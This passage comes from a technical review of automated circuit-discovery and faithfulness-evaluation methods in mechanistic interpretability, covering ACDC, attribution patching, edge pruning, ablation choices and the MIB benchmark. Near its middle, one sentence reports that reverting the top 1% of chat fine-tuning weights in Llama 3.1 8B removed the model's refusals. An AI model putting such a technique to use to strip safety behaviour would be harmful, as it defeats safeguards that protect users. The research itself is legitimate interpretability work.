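*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* states in an appendix that causal scrubbing inspired ACDC. Redwood's REMIX programme supported the work. In an early progress note, *automatic circuit discovery*, Conmy describes a first version built at Redwood with Haoxing Du.

Each deletion in ACDC is a small causal scrubbing test. The remaining graph is a hypothesis about which edges matter. ACDC fills the deleted edges with activations from another input and uses a single metric to judge whether the hypothesis has become much worse. Redwood's metric compared average losses, whereas ACDC compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's on each prompt. Better predictions on some prompts therefore can't offset worse ones on others, but the circuit also has to reproduce the model's noise.

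Like those in path patching, ACDC's hypotheses don't specify what a component represents, so they permit no swaps inside the circuit. ACDC also doesn't need a treeified model, because all the deleted edges take their values from the same corrupted prompt. Each component has only two outputs to track, the saved one from that prompt and the current one, and a single run tests the whole hypothesis. ACDC is still slow because a graph has many edges, but it avoids the large number of paths that makes scrubbing slow.

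ACDC's developers described it as complementary to causal scrubbing. They said that ACDC searches coarsely for circuits, while causal scrubbing tests a detailed account of one. Redwood had not finished its own automated search for hypotheses, and ACDC provided part of one.

In an early project, Chris Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The resulting graph pointed to an unexpected route through the word "is", where the model seemed to gather information about the name. They checked this by looking at attention patterns and patching particular paths. ACDC had automated the search for the circuit, but the researchers still chose the tests by hand. Most later work on automation went into making the search faster.

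### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), builds on an idea of Neel Nanda's. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are an edge's activations on the ordinary and corrupted prompts, and $L$ is the metric, then the effect of patching the edge is approximately

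$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The formula multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the metric. For example, if an edge carries 4 on the ordinary prompt and 6 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference falls by 0.3 for each unit of increase, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.6. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slopes for all the edges. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. For a single prompt on GPT-2 Large, *Query Circuits* (2025) measured a running time of about five hours for ACDC and less than ten seconds for EAP.

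EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the documentation task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size. Inaccurate estimates can still rank the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

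A zero slope can also be misleading. In the OR gate, changing either input slightly has no effect on the result while both are 1, so EAP gives both heads a score of zero and misses the whole circuit. EAP can't use KL divergence for the same reason. KL divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so its slope is zero for every edge.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, takes its name from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter. With $z$ and $z'$ for the token embeddings of the ordinary and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

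$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

They used $m = 5$ steps. In the OR gate, suppose both heads' outputs rise evenly from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from the corrupted prompt to the ordinary one. At the five steps they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.4. Each head gets a score of −0.4, so EAP-IG finds both, whereas ACDC finds one and EAP finds neither.

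Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by running each circuit alone. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the essential edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. On IOI, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP seems to come from ranking the top 50 or so edges more accurately, although its estimates weren't consistently closer to the true effects.

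Researchers still use EAP-IG. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) used it to study how steering changes a model's refusals, but took the gradients at the middle of each step instead of the end. This makes the approximation error shrink with the square of the number of steps, without extra computation.

### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for the whole set of edges together. They gave each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and changed the input of component $i$ to

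$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. If these are 4 and 6, a mask of 0.9 passes on 4.2. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence low while a penalty pushes the number of edges down. The model's own weights stay fixed. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

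The table compares the three methods on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit leaves out 96.6% of the model's edges, and the divergence is measured on separate test sentences.

| Method | 200 examples: KL divergence | 200 examples: time | 100,000 examples: KL divergence | 100,000 examples: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
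| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this size, the circuits from ACDC and EAP had a higher KL divergence than a coin flip between the two names would have. ACDC had looked much better on IOI when all the sentences followed one template. Edge pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it trains directly on KL divergence, which is also the score, but it also exactly recovered both of the Tracr circuits it was tested on. Its running time hardly grows with the amount of data because the team kept the number of training steps fixed.

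Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges, using 32 GPUs. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges answered 87% correctly, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses many of the same components in both cases. The team examined only a small region of the circuit by hand and left a full description of the components to later work.

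### Circuits of learned features

An attention head or a neuron often does several unrelated things, so even a correct circuit can be hard to label. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used smaller parts. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features out of a large learned collection:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

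Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the remainder that the autoencoder did not capture. Causal scrubbing allows an activation to be rewritten this way, as an approximation plus a remainder. Marks and colleagues treated both the features and the remainders as nodes. They estimated each node's effect from gradients, much as EAP-IG does, but averaged the gradients over blends of the node's two activations instead of blends of the token embeddings. They then kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

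For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, fewer than 100 feature and remainder nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because a single remainder node can carry as much information as a whole layer's output. Removing the remainders from the residual stream severely damaged the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since argued that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

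People rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons, and the team could describe how a small circuit worked. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies it, such as "that the managers like", and later ones make the matching verb more likely. But the team used a high threshold to keep the circuit small enough to label, and the remaining 86 nodes recovered only 21% of the model's performance.

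The team also used the labels to remove a gender bias from a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, and on balanced data it was right only 62% of the time. A person then read the labels of the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93% after retraining, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. Shlegeris had suggested judging explanations by this kind of practical success, which in this case did not require a complete account of the model.

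In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs, which show how features interact on a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the algorithm, which first replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's input and output using sparse features, and adds error terms for that prompt. When the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength, so the algorithm can calculate the weights without patching each edge. The graphs become very large, however, and the same study traced only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

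People have usually interpreted these graphs by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, human experts derived the final circuit after software had pruned the weak edges. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) instead used language models to label the features and sort them into groups. The grouping ignored each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the flow between features, and the test covered only 15 reference graphs for one model. Labels like these are the part of a hypothesis that ACDC left out, and causal scrubbing was designed to test them.

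### Search methods in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that gradient estimates and learned masks were the best ways to locate circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well. Among newer methods, *IBCircuit* (2026) adds adjustable noise to components and searches for the smallest set that still carries the information needed for the task. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to delete edges, and the trained agent also found circuits for behaviours it was not trained on.

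*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) combined gradient estimates and learned masks in a method that led the benchmark's public ranking in September 2026. Researchers had to retrain earlier mask methods for each circuit size. This one gives every component a score $s$ and draws a new circuit size $k$ at random for each training step. It sets each mask to $\sigma(s + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and the shift $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Training produces a single ranking of components, from which researchers can read off a circuit of any size. Arora and colleagues proved that the method's first training step is a version of the gradient estimate behind EAP, so further training amounts to correcting that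 estimate.

They also applied the method to the weight changes that turned the base model Llama 3.1 8B into a chatbot. Restoring the top 1% of the weights to their earlier values stopped the chatbot from refusing requests and left its other abilities intact.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, addressed the problem of backups. Patching the IOI circuit's name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching the backup name movers lowered it by 0.74, so the backups looked more important. They then held other downstream components at their normal values so that these could not compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. Their method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of components have a large effect together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

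On one task with Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower. Training on sets improved the results for all three models in the study, but holding every downstream component fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama. The study therefore supports searching for sets more strongly than the remedy in the IOI example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the best circuit depends on its purpose. Arora and colleagues' method looks for components that can sustain a behaviour alone, while JuntaLearner usually looks for components whose removal stops the behaviour. These two sets can differ when the model has backup components.

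All of these patching methods depend on the researcher's choice of corrupted prompts, and a different choice can produce a different circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits without corrupted prompts. The researchers wrote several paraphrases of each prompt, calculated how the loss would respond to small changes in the model's weights, and averaged over the paraphrases to cancel out the effects of wording. Within each layer, they looked for the few directions that these responses shared across prompts, and ranked heads and MLP matrices by their share in those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from the EAP family, and the top ten heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to the published circuit. The search drops resampling, the part of causal scrubbing that ACDC had kept, but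 Zhang and colleagues still evaluated their rankings by swapping in activations from corrupted prompts.

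## Measuring the faithfulness of circuits

A search method can return circuits of any size, so researchers need a score to choose between them. The usual one is faithfulness. A researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures how well the model still does the task, for example by the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. The score places this result, $m(C)$, on a scale from the fully ablated model, $m(\emptyset)$, to the intact model, $m(M)$:

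$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Suppose the right name's logit is 3 higher than the wrong name's in the intact model and 1 lower in the fully ablated model. One head works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit, and lowers the difference by 1. A circuit that contains everything else has a difference of 4, so its faithfulness is $(4+1)/(3+1) = 125\%$. It does the task better than the full model because it omits that head. If the circuit also mistakenly omitted a helpful head worth 1 logit, the two errors would cancel and it would score exactly 100%.

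Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without the ablated baseline, as $m(C)/m(M)$. By that formula the first circuit would score 133%.

Faithfulness and causal scrubbing's loss recovered both score a damaged model on a scale where 100% matches the intact model. A faithfulness test damages only the parts outside the circuit, whereas causal scrubbing also swaps activations inside it. For loss recovered, 0% usually means the undamaged model with shuffled labels, while for faithfulness it means an ablated model, so the faithfulness scale depends on the type of ablation.

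### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested how much these choices matter. They described an ablation experiment in terms of six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLP layers; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths in the treeified model |
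| Replacement | An activation from another input, a mean, zero, or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on a corrupted prompt |
| Target | The circuit, or everything else |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues' main case was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had specified as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested by ablating whole nodes. Ablating edges instead raised the scores substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination that best matched the original claim,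 ablating edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The score also depended on smaller details. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means. It also changed depending on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first, as the IOI paper does, gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 138\%$. On a few real prompts the percentage reached tens of thousands, presumably because the intact model's logit difference, which is the denominator, was close to zero. Even apart from these extremes, the percentage varied widely between prompts. Miller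 and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

They found similar problems with two other circuits. For the Python documentation circuit, mean ablation of edges gave much better results than resampling. For a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, which is worse than guessing. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the model received evidence for a wrong answer. With mean ablation, the fully ablated model was correct about a third of the time, the same as random guessing. The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to learn where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

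Even in a compiled model, whose mechanism is known, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One such model calculates the proportion of x's among the tokens so far, and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the edge essential. ACDC had scored badly on two compiled models when it used corrupted prompts, but its developers had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined them by resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

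They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation over similar sentences if they take that decision as given. They also recommended testing a circuit at the level of detail at which it was specified, so a circuit specified as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges.

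Miller and colleagues cite causal scrubbing as a rigorous way to evaluate circuits, but they left it out of their experiments because the treeified model has too many paths. Causal scrubbing specifies what to ablate and what to replace it with, but researchers still have to choose the dataset and how finely to divide the model.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Claudia Shi and colleagues addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by turning three properties of an ideal circuit into tests. The paper cites causal scrubbing as an earlier formal approach to faithfulness, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both the paper and the original causal scrubbing write-up.

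- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The test allows a margin of 10 percentage points, so the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's performance. Any relation means that the rest of the model still holds information about the task.
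- **Minimality:** every edge should matter. The team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the effect. It repeated this thousands of times to learn what removing a useless edge looks like. A real edge should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

The team applied the tests to two compiled models and four circuits that researchers had found in trained ones.

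| Circuit | Circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | always tied | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of inputs | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text lists the documentation circuit as minimal, but according to an appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed the minimality test, and fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges stood out from random ones. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

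The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because the test was too weak to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of each difference, so a circuit that did much better than the full model on half the prompts and much worse on the rest would pass.

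Two easier tests compared the published circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the induction and documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. This is better evidence for the published circuits than a faithfulness percentage alone, because it rules out that a random selection would have done as well.

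The other easy test checked whether ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model, and all the circuits passed. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from matched prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. One possible reason is that replacing every activation gives the model consistent activations from a single prompt, while replacing only some of them mixes activations from two conflicting prompts.

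### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An explanation of a model should also predict the model's errors, but rare errors barely affect an average over a dataset. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

The table shows their results for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Each cell gives faithfulness, then the percentage of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced. Optimal ablation replaces each activation with a constant trained to do the least damage.

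| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 96%; 15% | 64%; 41% | 91%; 10% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 117%; 12% | 89%; 25% | 87%; 8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99%; 42% | 91%; 51% | 99%; 44% |
| Edge pruning, about 260 edges | 149%; 11% | 100%; 18% | 97%; 15% |

There are only two possible answers, so guessing at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduce fewer because they give the right answer when the model doesn't. Under mean ablation, they agreed with the model on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right. With resampling, the published circuit reproduced more of the errors, but its agreement on the prompts the model got right fell from 99.5% to 91%.

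The researchers then looked for components missing from the published circuit and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new data, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the remaining prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. The new data contained 26,000 prompts but only 225 errors, so the larger circuit matched about 137 more errors and lost agreement on about 106 other prompts. Overall agreement therefore hardly changed, although the larger circuit is much more useful for explaining why the model fails.

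Circuits have trouble reproducing a model's errors partly because the errors are close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. On a set of hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B preserved 80% of the model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. When the researchers compared only questions on which the model was equally undecided, the circuit preserved 47% of the right answers and no longer did worse on the wrong ones. On the IOI task, the gap between right and wrong answers remained.

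### The least damaging replacement

Redwood Research chose resampling because it gives later components ordinary values. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that this overstates how much a component matters. They cite causal scrubbing as a source of resampling ablation and separate its effects into two. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts information about a different input, which can mislead the model or contradict what its other components represent. They wanted to measure deletion alone, so they looked for the constant $a$ that keeps the model's output closest to normal:

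$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on $x$ with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the original. Gradient descent finds the constant $a$, usually starting from the mean.

In the earlier example, one component outputs 4 or 6 depending on the order of two names, and the next subtracts 5. If the logit difference between the names is three times the result, the model normally gives its answer a probability of 95%.

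| Replacement | Effect on the model | Average KL divergence from normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always gives the same name, with near certainty | 7.3 |
| 4 or 6, from a random sentence | Gives 95% to the wrong name half of the time | 1.36 |
| 5, the optimal constant | Gives each name 50% | 0.50 |

All three replacements remove all the component's information about the sentence. In Li and Janson's terms, the difference between 1.36 and 0.50 is spoofing. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better than the optimal constant. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the average result can't be better than that of the best constant.

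For the median head or MLP layer on the IOI task, optimal ablation had 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. Circuits of 1,000 edges had a KL divergence 88% lower with optimal ablation than with resampling. Li and Janson also replaced the noise in causal tracing, which Redwood had criticised, with an optimal constant. In GPT-2 XL, this located factual recall more precisely. The highest effect for a group of five attention layers rose from 20% to 43%, while the average for a range of apparently unimportant groups fell from 7% to 2%.

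Li and Janson also argued from the circuits that people had traced by hand. With other types of ablation, a computer search found IOI circuits that were smaller than the published one and had about 85% lower divergence. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. They took this as a sign that optimal ablation is the fairer test, since careful researchers had presumably found the important parts. But that assumes the published circuits are nearly right, which the tests by Shi and colleagues and the missing errors both give reason to doubt.

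The optimal constant in the example is 5, a value that the component never outputs. Redwood had rejected mean ablation partly because it can insert such values. Redwood's example of a model trained with dropout shows the conflict with optimal ablation even more clearly. Optimal ablation would select the constant that makes module M2 look silent, so its backup M3 would take over and M2 would seem unimportant. Li and Janson would accept that result, because they ask how well the model could have done without the component. Redwood asked whether the model depends on the component's output matching the current input, and here it does.

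The objection matters most for intermediate scores. If a component has no effect on the model's output, swapping in its activation from another input does no damage, so spoofing can't make that part of a hypothesis fail. But spoofing exaggerates the effect of leaving out a component that matters slightly. A scrubbing score of 50% could therefore reflect many small omissions, each of which the swaps made worse, and this supports Nanda's complaint about clumsy ablations. Optimal ablation can't replace the swaps inside a circuit, however, because a single constant can't preserve a feature such as "the first digit is greater than 3".

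### Components that seem to compensate

When researchers ablate one component, others often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early case. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers compensate in the language model Chinchilla 7B and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream and part to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head, and they doubted that it had a single explanation.

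Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. One of Redwood's arguments for resampling was that a component sending a false signal would not trigger its backups, whereas removing its signal might. McGrath's team and Rushing and Nanda both observed self-repair while using forms of resampling, which weakens that argument. Causal scrubbing has a better defence against backups because it resamples everything outside a hypothesis at once.

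Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposed that the compensating components don't respond to damage at all. They worked with pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail, and measured any replacement value $v$ by its dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first. If the component outputs 4 on the current prompt and 6 on its partner, then $m = 5$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\lambda = 5 - v$.

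| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Partner prompt | 6 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | +5 |

In this case, zero ablation multiplies the signal by five instead of deleting it as intended. With resampling, the dose depends on the other input. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be far from zero when the two activations are close together, because the formula divides by the gap between them. In ordinary ablation experiments, the dose therefore varies from prompt to prompt without the researcher choosing it.

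The team asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The team changed the dose at these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

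The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of them, which the team called counterweights. A counterweight opposes the main neurons even when the model is intact. When a researcher removes the signal it opposes, the opposition disappears, so the component seems to compensate for the removal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

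The evidence comes mainly from one task, in which the answer is read at a single token. The team also chose components whose effects on the vocabulary were easy to interpret, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

Nanda and Shlegeris disagreed about components that cancel each other out. Shlegeris was right that an explanation is incomplete if it omits a counterweight that is active in the intact model. But the extra damage or recovery after an ablation also depends on the dose, as Nanda suspected, so its size is a poor guide to how much the explanation has missed. The straight-line law also implies that resampling and mean ablation should give the same average contribution for a counterweight when their average doses are equal. They can still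 give different losses, because the loss rises more for a large error than it falls for an equally large gain.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can't compare their results if they each choose their own ablation. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, fixes the models, prompts and replacement activations. Its four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and its tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has an altered version that leads to a different answer, and MIB replaces all activations outside a circuit with those from the altered prompt. Like causal scrubbing, it uses real activations from other inputs, but its circuit scores don't depend on claims about what the components represent.

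For each method, researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and then calculates two scores.

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit–model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and 100%. Zero is best.

CPR rewards circuits that outperform the model. Suppose one method's circuits have faithfulness 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at three equally weighted sizes, and another's have 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The first method has the higher CPR (1.00 against 0.97), although its circuits match the model less closely (a CMD of 0.33 against 0.03). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining the model's whole algorithm.

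The table gives some of the competition's results for IOI, on test data that the entrants couldn't see.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Qwen-2.5: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | not given | 0.72 | not given |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Filtering out unstable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
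| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Filtering had the best overall CMD score, and the combined method had the best overall CPR score. The leading CMD scores are so close to zero that they hardly differ. The path method's results show that success on one model didn't guarantee success on another.

The two scores in a row must describe different circuits. A curve that averages 2.43 is at least 1.43 away from 1 on average, so its CMD couldn't be 0.03. Methods evidently select different edges for each score. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which introduced a method about as good as EAP-IG, reports a CMD of 0.01 to 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97 to 1.00 for EAP-IG on IOI. Those two scores could describe the same circuits. CPRs from different papers may therefore mean different things, even for the same method and task.

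Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. They average over size on a linear scale, so the range from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any method does well. This can hide large differences between methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful.

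Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed a measure that plots circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which rewards methods that find good small circuits. They also added two scores for the effect of removing the circuit. "Kill" is the resulting loss of performance, as a share of the loss from patching every candidate component. It reaches 100% when the two losses are equal, which is Wang and colleagues' completeness test for the case where the set of removed heads is the whole circuit. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. For example, if removing a circuit destroys 90% of performance on its own task and an average of 30% on four others, the net score is 60%. A circuit of components that the model needs for every task would have a net score near zero.

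These measures change the ranking. The IOI circuits that Arora and colleagues' leading method found in GPT-2 small considerably outperformed the model, which raises their CPR scores. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that, on the benchmark's public test data, one untuned run of JuntaLearner beat that method's published circuits on CMD, kill and net.

MIB's second track comes closer to testing an explanation. Entrants claim that a particular part of an activation represents a variable, such as the country a city is in. The benchmark then swaps that part between inputs (an interchange intervention) and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should if the claim is true. A wrong claim about what a component represents can therefore fail. In the 2025 competition, three teams entered the circuit track and one entered this track.

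## Attempts at complete explanations in sparse models and in proofs

Benchmarks such as MIB score a circuit on how well it preserves a model's performance, even if nobody understands how the circuit works. A few groups kept causal scrubbing's original aim of explaining a whole behaviour and showing that the explanation is right. Researchers at OpenAI trained models with a simpler internal structure, and a team funded by ARC turned explanations into mathematical proofs.

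### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in its vector). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections by training GPT-2-style models on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They lowered the share of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, which left each neuron with too few connections to spread a concept over many channels.

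The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible completions each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. Each node was a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The team used gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep, and froze each of the others at its average over the training text. This removes more information than the IOI test did, because that test averaged only over similar sentences. For example, an average over all kinds of code doesn't preserve the fact that the current line is inside a list.

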